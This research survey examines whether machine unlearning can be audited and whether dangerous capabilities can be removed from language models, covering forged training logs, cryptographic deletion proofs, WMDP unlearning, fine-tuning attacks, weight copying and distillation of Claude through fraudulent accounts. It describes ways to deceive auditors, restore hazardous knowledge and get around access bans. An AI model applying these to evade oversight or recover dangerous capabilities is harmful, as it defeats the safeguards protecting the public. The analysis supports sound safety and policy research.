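The main tests used image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave models that generate text or images for later work. The deceptive providers in their tests were also trying to fool checks of a model's outputs, not the new verifier. Zhou and colleagues argue that deceiving the verifier would require coordinated changes throughout the model, which would be much harder than changing its answers.

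The auditor needs the original model, the new one, a set of retained records and a copy of the records the provider was supposed to remove. Someone therefore has to keep the disputed data until the audit is over. The auditor also has to trust the software that reports the representations. The method doesn't verify that the audited model is the deployed one, so a provider could submit an unlearned model for inspection and keep serving the original.

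### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an outsider with full access to the weights cannot prove from them which dataset the provider used, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from the update that training software makes after each batch, which is an average over the batch's records:

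new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × (sum of the gradients of the b records)

b is the number of records in the batch, η (eta) sets the step size, and a record's gradient describes how the error on that record changes with each weight. The update depends only on the average gradient, so two batches of different records with the same average produce exactly the same new weights.

Two large batches from the same source will usually change the weights in almost the same way, whichever records they contain. If individual gradients have a total variance of σ², the average of b randomly chosen gradients has a variance of σ²/b. The probability that this average is at least ε away from its expected value is therefore at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent for batches of 100,000.

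This undermines an obvious form of audit, in which the provider logs every batch and the weights after each step, and the auditor repeats some of the steps. A dishonest provider could keep the old weights and rewrite the log, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. It would replace each batch that contained the deleted record with one that has nearly the same effect on the weights, so the auditor's results would still closely match the log.

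They tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after a substituted step differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from just 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that being close to a retrained model is a bad definition of unlearning, because a provider could sometimes meet it by doing nothing. They also conclude that an auditor can check only that the provider ran a particular procedure, since neither the weights nor a log of them proves anything about the data.

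The first conclusion weakens the retraining standard less than it weakens definitions that compare individual models, because the standard compares probabilities. A provider cannot meet it just by showing that retraining *could* have produced the old weights. But the second conclusion still holds, because an auditor receives one model and cannot determine the probabilities from it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on retraining generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of independence on the model's outputs instead. That would be easier to measure, but if the provider supplies the outputs, the test has the problem that Zhou and colleagues demonstrated.

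### How convincing is a forged log?

Later researchers have disputed whether such forgery is a threat in practice. An auditor who repeats a training step rarely gets exactly the recorded weights, because different hardware and software may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to accept some discrepancy, and a forger has to stay within that limit to avoid detection.

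Baluta and colleagues argued for allowing no discrepancy and proved that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) considered this too strict when the original hardware and software are no longer available. They instead measured the ordinary discrepancies for several kinds of network. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who knew the normal level of error could easily detect them. Thudi and colleagues had not compared the 10⁻⁶ error they achieved with ordinary rounding error.

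A better forger might construct a substitute batch instead of searching for one. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues express this task as a system of equations that can have infinitely many solutions. Most are useless, because a photograph's pixels must have values between 0 and 255 and its label must be a real category. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for relatively simple models.

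*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable substitutes are. Suppose d numbers describe each record, and changes in r independent directions barely affect its gradient. Under certain conditions, the volume of possible records whose gradients lie within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). With d = 12, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, before multiplying by a constant. A forger would therefore need very unusual records, which an auditor could look for by comparing the logged batches with ordinary data.

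These replies are persuasive for data such as photographs, where exact repeats are uncommon, but less so for text. Dixit and colleagues assume that the data are not concentrated at particular points, but the training text that Liu and colleagues examined was full of templates and near-duplicates. A provider could replace a deleted page with an almost identical page from another site, and the substitute would look normal. Thudi and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with two friends who lent identical bricks. It is then unclear whether the provider is cheating at all, since the content remains in the data from another source.

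### Cryptographic proofs of the procedure

Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that the procedure is what needs checking, and use cryptography to prove that the provider followed it. Their main tool is a SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the private data used in the computation.

The users and the provider first agree on exact procedures for training and unlearning, including any random seeds. The provider then publishes hashes of the model, the training data and a list of deleted records. Whenever it adds data, it must prove that it trained the new model by the agreed procedure and that none of the new records is on the deletion list.

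When a user requests a deletion, the provider runs the agreed unlearning procedure, moves the record from the training data to the deletion list and publishes new hashes. It then proves that it did this correctly and that no record is in both the training data and the deletion list. The user receives a separate proof that the record is on the deletion list, and therefore not in the training data. Records can be added to the deletion list but not removed, so the provider cannot quietly return one to the training data later.

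Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider has only a negligible chance of proving that it deleted a record and then training on it again undetected. But users, or an auditor they trust, must check every later update. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a proof of secure erasure, like Perito and Tsudik's for small devices, could make these checks unnecessary, though they call secure erasure a difficult problem itself.

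The cost is the main obstacle. The researchers used a server with 256 GB of memory and trained very small models on 100 records, each described by ten numbers, with three passes through the data:

| Task | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Remove 10 records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Remove 10 records by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
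| Remove 10 records by training in reverse | 53 s | 20 s |
| Train a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Another version of the proof system reduces checking time to a second, after about eight minutes of one-off preparation, but producing a proof of training takes about 34 minutes, a time that grows in proportion to the amount of data.

A crude calculation suggests that this kind of proof would be far too slow for a large language model. The four-neuron network has about 50 weights and processed 300 records, counting repeats, so the proof took about a tenth of a second per weight per record. At that rate, and counting each token as a record, a proof for FlexOlmo's public model, with 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, would take about 20 trillion years. Better proof systems and many parallel machines would help, but even if they made the proof a billion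 times faster, it would still take about 20,000 years.

The proofs in the table that require less computation also verify weaker procedures. Subtracting the updates logged for a record ignores the record's effect on all later updates, and the cryptographic proof shows only that the provider did the subtraction correctly. Guo and colleagues' certified removal has a mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee does not prove that the provider followed the method. A convincing audit needs both a procedure that works and evidence that the provider carried it out.

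Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computing, but warn that a provider could still forge the result by running the computation correctly on substitute records, so an auditor may also have to control where the data come from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a similar proof system and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitutes.

The system of Eisenhofer and colleagues has a related gap. It attaches an identifier to every record, so the same photograph under a new user's name counts as a different record. A provider could delete a photograph, then invent a user and add it again. A public log of additions would reveal the match, but the match would not prove cheating, because an honest user might have submitted the same picture.

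The proof also applies only to the model whose hash the provider published. Users still need evidence that this model is answering them, which would take either a further proof for each answer or attestation by trusted hardware. The proof does not cover the old weights. A provider can unlearn the record perfectly, publish a valid proof and still keep a copy of the original model, and no message it sends can prove that it hasn't.

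## Can a capability be removed, and can its absence be shown?

A government that fears a model could help someone build a biological weapon wants the model to be unable to help, whichever texts the developer used to train it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability, without mentioning training data, as the ability to perform a particular type of task.

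### How a capability differs from a record

A capability can't be located the way a record can, even in the training data, because text can teach a skill without being about it. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents, some of which happened to quote a few words of French. A search of that collection for French documents to delete would have found little.

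Useful and dangerous skills also draw on the same material. Much of the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines would also help someone make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. A model may also use what remains to work out part of what is missing, just as it can infer a deleted fact from related ones.

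Under the retraining standard, a model that has unlearned a record must match one trained without that record. The standard has no obvious comparison model for a capability, because someone first has to decide which records to leave out, and a model trained without them may still have the capability. The model may also gain the capability after release, when a user fine-tunes it on new text or puts a relevant document in the prompt.

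### Unlearning after training

Most research on removing dangerous capabilities measures knowledge instead, because knowledge is easier to test. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, such as its components or precursors, so that the benchmark itself does little harm. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

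Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which changes how a model processes hazardous text. For a text x, let M₀(x) be the original model's internal signals at a chosen layer and M(x) those of the model being changed. The method first finds a direction h. This is the difference between the original model's signals when a prompt calls it a novice in a hazardous subject and its signals when the prompt calls it an expert. Further training then minimises the sum of two terms:

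‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖², averaged over hazardous text

α · ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², averaged over ordinary text

The first term pushes the signals towards the novice's by an amount c. The second, weighted by α, keeps the processing of ordinary text close to the original. A later version, RMU, pushes the signals in a random direction instead, and most researchers now use it for comparison.

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. The original method brought two models close to that level:

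| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 65.5 → 29.3% | 42.9 → 24.9% | 58.5 → 57.0% |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | 76.3 → 30.9% | 45.8 → 29.2% | 72.9 → 69.0% |

The general score does not reflect some of the unintended damage. Zephyr also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the targets.

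Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal signals could barely pick out the right answers. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer failed after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded in fewer than 50 on the original model. But they ran that search on only one question from each of two subjects.

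*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on a model with 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could reverse every method that left the model useful. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Researchers have since found that unlearning can fail even when nobody is trying to recover the knowledge. Many users compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when weights are reduced to four bits. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust method but tests it only against further training, and warns that practitioners may rely too heavily on unlearning as a safety guarantee.

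### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on potentially dangerous biology. Their software flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, for the last 50 billion tokens, they used a small language model to identify the harmless documents among those flagged and put them back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

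The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they scored no better than chance on the hazardous biology questions. They also withstood much more retraining than unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and still found substantial resistance. Defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

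The filtered models could still use information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and when the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, made the models worse at reading the abstracts. No defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

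Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than for others. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

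Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on another subject could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

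Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that their filter misses, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. Their filter also selects text by subject, but ideally it would remove the text that most improves the unwanted capability. These can be different texts, as the French phrases in GPT-2's training data show.

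### Confining a capability to removable weights

A filter must classify an enormous collection of text, and every hazardous document it misses becomes ordinary training data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to reduce the harm from these misses by steering what a model learns about a subject into weights that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the AI company Anthropic, developed this method into selective gradient masking.

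They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of 32 attention heads (components that relate each token to earlier ones). The software then treated three groups of articles differently:

| Articles | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Only the reserved weights change |
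| A tenth of the rest | The reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them |
| All others | Every weight can change, as in normal training |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The third group inevitably contains some biology that the labels missed. But once the reserved weights have started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than it changes the other weights.

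Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

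With this method, the Wikipedia model needed only about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level on general subjects. These models are very small by current standards. Shilov and colleagues expect them to be as vulnerable as filtered models to documents supplied in the prompt.

Roland and colleagues scaled up the idea to a model with 5 billion weights, which has a shared core and a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. One training run produces a model from which the developer can remove any combination of modules, while filtering would take a new run for each combination. In their main experiment with real subjects, however, half of the time the text on a sensitive subject also changed the core. This helped the model learn the subject, but the weights left after deletion had been trained on the sensitive text. Such a model would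 be unlikely to meet the retraining standard for that text, even if it performed almost as badly on the subject as a filtered model.

Both designs have to be in place before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to existing mixture-of-experts models. They find the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and add copies of them to the model. They then continue training, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually fades. Finally, they remove the copies and use RMU to suppress some of the hazardous knowledge that is left. Part of it remains in the original experts and in weights that this process never changes.

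The original 35-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 83.2 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, and the finished model scored 32.4 per cent. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the finished model's score rose to 42.8 per cent, while that of a model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, recovering almost nine-tenths of the loss.

Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and cut them out again afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge during the fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep improving its own model without undoing the removal, but weaker evidence that the removal would survive training by an outsider who has only the released version.

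All these modular designs also let the developer keep the complete model for trusted users. Roland and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a vaccine researcher may need knowledge that the public should not have. The capability is therefore missing only from the public's copy. If the developer serves both versions from one set of weights, access depends on software that switches modules on and off, which is another form of application-level control.

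### What a failed test can prove

Suppose an auditor gives a model a large set of tests for a capability, and the model fails them all. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the auditor also has to assume that a model with the capability would have passed at least one test, and the test results cannot support that assumption.

Let s(M, t) be model M's score under test conditions t, T the set of conditions that the auditor tried, and U all the conditions that any user could create. Since T is only a part of U:

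highest s(M, t) for t in T ≤ highest s(M, t) for t in U

An auditor measures what a model does in tests, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Tests give only a lower bound on that. More tests can raise the bound, but repeated failures to elicit a capability don't set an upper bound. An auditor also can't try every prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

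Their results on WMDP's biology questions show how far apart the two sides can be:

| Unlearning method | Ordinary questions | Best attack using prompts | Best attack that modifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

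Representation rerouting left nearly all the knowledge available to anyone who could change the weights, but an auditor who used only prompts would have found it almost perfect. The model scored near chance on ordinary questions, and the best of five prompt-based attacks added just two points. The method in the last row held up much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

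The type of question also affects whether a capability appears to be gone. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut a small model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4 per cent. The same model's score on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and could still pick the right answer from a list. An auditor who tested only open-ended requests would have mistaken the refusals for lost knowledge.

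Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Even an accurate measure of knowledge is only indirect evidence of a capability. Li and colleagues note that a model may know many hazardous facts but lack the reasoning ability to combine them into a workable plan.

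### Tests that modify the model

Che and colleagues argue for testing AI models by changing their weights or internal signals as well as their prompts, much as engineers often test a structure under heavier loads than it will ever carry. These tests are realistic for a model whose weights are public, because any user can make such changes. If people can reach a model only through a company's servers, the tests provide a safety margin against prompts that nobody has yet discovered.

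Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of the unlearned model, taken from different stages of the eight methods. On 64 of them, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. On 60, it did at least as well as confidential attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Because of the five exceptions, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what other attacks could recover, not a guaranteed upper limit. All the versions came from the same original model, so other models may behave differently.

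In these tests, a high score after fine-tuning on biology text might reflect knowledge the model has just gained rather than knowledge it already had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids this problem. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with the hazardous subject, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could not have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so that knowledge must have survived in their weights.

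Che and colleagues' experiments used at most 128 training examples, very few from which to learn the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. This also suggests that the models still had the knowledge. With longer training, it is harder to tell whether a model is recovering a capability or learning it anew, so the auditor needs a control, a similar model that never had the capability. If the first model learns much faster than the control, it probably retained the capability. If both learn at the same speed, there is no sign that it did.

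An auditor can run these tests only with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but results from different laboratories have been hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and settings. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one framework with standard scores.

### Relearning cost as a measure

Since no test can show that a capability is absent, a developer could make a claim about how hard it would be to restore. The relearning cost is the least training that brings a model back to the level it would have had without the removal. The useful figure is a ratio:

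R = relearning cost of the treated model ÷ relearning cost of a model that never had the capability

A ratio near 1 means that the removal was as good as never having trained on the subject. A ratio near 0 means that the capability was only hidden. Shilov and colleagues published the numbers needed to calculate it for their Wikipedia models. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, which allows a comparison with learning the subject the first time:

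| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 62% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 67% |

With the stricter filter as the control, R is 1 for selective gradient masking and about 0.14 for RMU. Even the filtered models needed less biology text than the original training data contained, probably because they could already read English and knew a good deal about related subjects. The right baseline for learning from scratch is therefore a model that knows everything except the subject in question, since an untrained model would be misleading.

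These ratios do not carry over from one experiment to another. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took only 1.5 times as much training after filtering whole documents as it did after RMU, but 13 times as much after removing single tokens. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the ratio for filtering whole articles was more than six. The subjects, model sizes and training text all differed, so a developer could not use a published figure to describe its own model.

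Roland and colleagues use a related measure that fixes the amount of retraining in advance. They call it the compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps for an ordinary model to reach the treated model's loss ÷ steps for it to reach its own final loss

Both figures refer to text on the removed subject. A ratio of 0.6 means the treated model predicts such text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. When half the training data had no labels, the modular design achieved 0.60 and filtering 0.85. Such figures look high because predicting any text depends largely on general command of the language. In a test with children's stories, a model that had never seen a topic still scored 0.65 on it. To detect hidden knowledge, Roland and colleagues fine-tune the model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject and measure the ratio again. They describe this as a test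 against an adversary with limited resources.

Measuring how much training it takes to restore a removed capability has the same weakness as any other capability test: it can make the removal look more effective than it was. If a team restores the capability with 92 million tokens, somebody with better text or a better training method might need only 10 million. The experiment gives an upper bound on the training needed, just as a failed exam gives a lower bound on ability.

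The cost also depends on what the adversary already has. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many people could afford. They think the main obstacle would be obtaining good text on a truly dangerous subject, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A state laboratory that already has such text would not face that obstacle.

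A defensible claim therefore has to name the model, the subject, the methods tried and the amount of training. For example, a developer might state that after 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, by every method on a published list, its model scored no higher than a control given the same training. An auditor with the weights could repeat that experiment. The control is the expensive part, because for a frontier model it would mean training a second large model on filtered data. A developer could compare smaller pairs of models and extrapolate, but that is risky because of the possible reversal that Rathi and Radford describe.

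The claim would also need a separate test with documents in the prompt, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions from an abstract without any retraining.

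## What remains after the weights have been copied or distilled?

An auditor who tests, fine-tunes or inspects a model learns about one set of weights. Whatever the developer removed from those weights may survive elsewhere if somebody has an exact copy of the original file or has trained another model on the original's answers. An exact copy keeps everything, including memorised text, but software can recognise it by its hash. A distilled model usually keeps only part of what the original could do, and it need not share any weights with the original, so comparing files will not reveal it.

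### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files that anyone can download. A copy can do everything the original can, and a person who runs it on their own machine never has to contact the developer again.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, mostly through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the downloads.

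These download totals do not show how many copies exist. Automated software may fetch the same file every time it runs a test, which inflates the count. The totals can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and install it across a large data centre, cloud services keep their own copies, and some users get their models from other sites. A regulator could not use the totals to list who holds the weights.

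Many people also modify what they download. In February 2026, 69 per cent of the new fine-tuned and adapted models that Lambert and Brand counted were based on Qwen. They identified each model's parent from a tag on its Hugging Face page. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 per cent of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original. A modified model has a different hash from its parent but may still contain most of what the parent memorised. Anyone trying to withdraw that content would have to trace all the parent's descendants, and couldn't do so from the tags if any were missing.

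### What happened when companies withdrew models

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded their copies to Hugging Face and the software site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

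Advance warning gives people even more time to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users organised to save the models and shared software for copying them in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model".

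The reporter could find the models because two researchers had recorded the hashes of the deleted files, and the users had built an index matching each hash to a new address. Hugging Face could search for exact public copies in the same way. But the search would miss private copies and any copy with even one changed weight, because the change gives the file a new hash.

Withdrawing a closed model is much easier, because its developer keeps the weights and customers only send it questions. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Such a ban can stop public use within hours without destroying anything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares Fable 5's price in August with those of its rivals, so the weights had evidently survived.

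Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and declined to impose one. Such a ban could have prevented new releases, but the copies people already had would still have worked.

### How soon open models catch up

Removing a capability from a closed model achieves less if an open model with the same capability is about to appear. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to estimate how long open models take to match closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

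On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

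Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer. An index also averages many abilities, so an open model can match a closed one overall and still lack a particular dangerous skill, especially if its developer filtered the training data. Even so, if a regulator had a capability removed only from closed models, the public might be able to download an open model with that capability within a few months.

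### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student on them as on any other text.

A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can give the student more information. For each position in the text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student tries to match all of them. A common measure of the gap is:

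loss = sum over every token v of p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) ÷ p_S(v))

Here p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss is about 0.50. If training moves the student to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A single sampled answer would show the student only one of the three tokens.

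Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so a deletion request may concern a whole family of models. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (2025) points out that removing data from a teacher usually means retraining the student from scratch, because the data's influence spreads through everything the student learned. The paper proposes dividing the teacher into parts, similar to the shards of Bourtoule and colleagues, and using each part to teach only certain portions of the student's data. After a deletion, the developer has to repeat only the affected portions of the student's training. The method requires the developer to control both models and plan ahead, so it doesn't help when a competitor has distilled the developer's model.

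### Large-scale distillation of Claude

A competitor needs only an account to train its own model on another model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this, alleging more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
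|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek step-by-step examples to train on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

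Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the accusation. It also had the best view of the traffic, and says it traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records. None of the laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

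These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the laboratories collected Claude's outputs, but they do not measure how much the resulting models gained. Measuring that would require comparing a model trained on those outputs with a similar model trained without them.

Anthropic responded by improving its detection of suspicious patterns, tightening account checks, sharing information with other companies and working on making Claude's outputs less useful for training. These measures can limit future distillation. But if Anthropic later removed a capability from Claude, the laboratories would still have the old answers and any models they had trained on them.

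### How much data has to leave the building

The two kinds of leak also differ in size. A model with a trillion weights, roughly the size of Ergo, takes up about 1 terabyte if each weight occupies one byte. Anthropic does not give the length of the exchanges, but suppose each contained 1,000 tokens and each token took four bytes:

16,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes

The exchanges are about a sixteenth of the size of the weights. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the weights would take about 22 hours to send and the exchanges less than an hour and a half. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange, and coding sessions can be long. If exchanges averaged about 16,000 tokens, they would take up as much space as the weights.

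The way the data leave matters more than the total. Nobody outside the company normally receives a closed model's weights, so a terabyte leaving the machines that store them should trigger an alarm. The model's answers leave all the time because customers pay for them. If 16 million exchanges are spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account has about 670, or less than 3 megabytes of text under the same assumptions. A per-account limit low enough to prevent this would also block many ordinary customers.

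Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything it memorised, while someone who distils the model gets a smaller amount of data, limited to its answers to their prompts. If the model refuses to discuss a dangerous subject, those answers contain few direct examples of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every answer that mentions an unwanted subject does not always make distillation safe. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model could pick up a trait from data that appeared unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

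Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

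The original experiments found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both begin with weights w₀, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table that describes how the outputs on the unrelated data change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is:

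Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's shift, and usually moves it closer, whatever the data are about. The calculation does not predict how strongly the trait will appear. If the models start from different weights, the guarantee no longer holds, because their outputs also differ for many other reasons.

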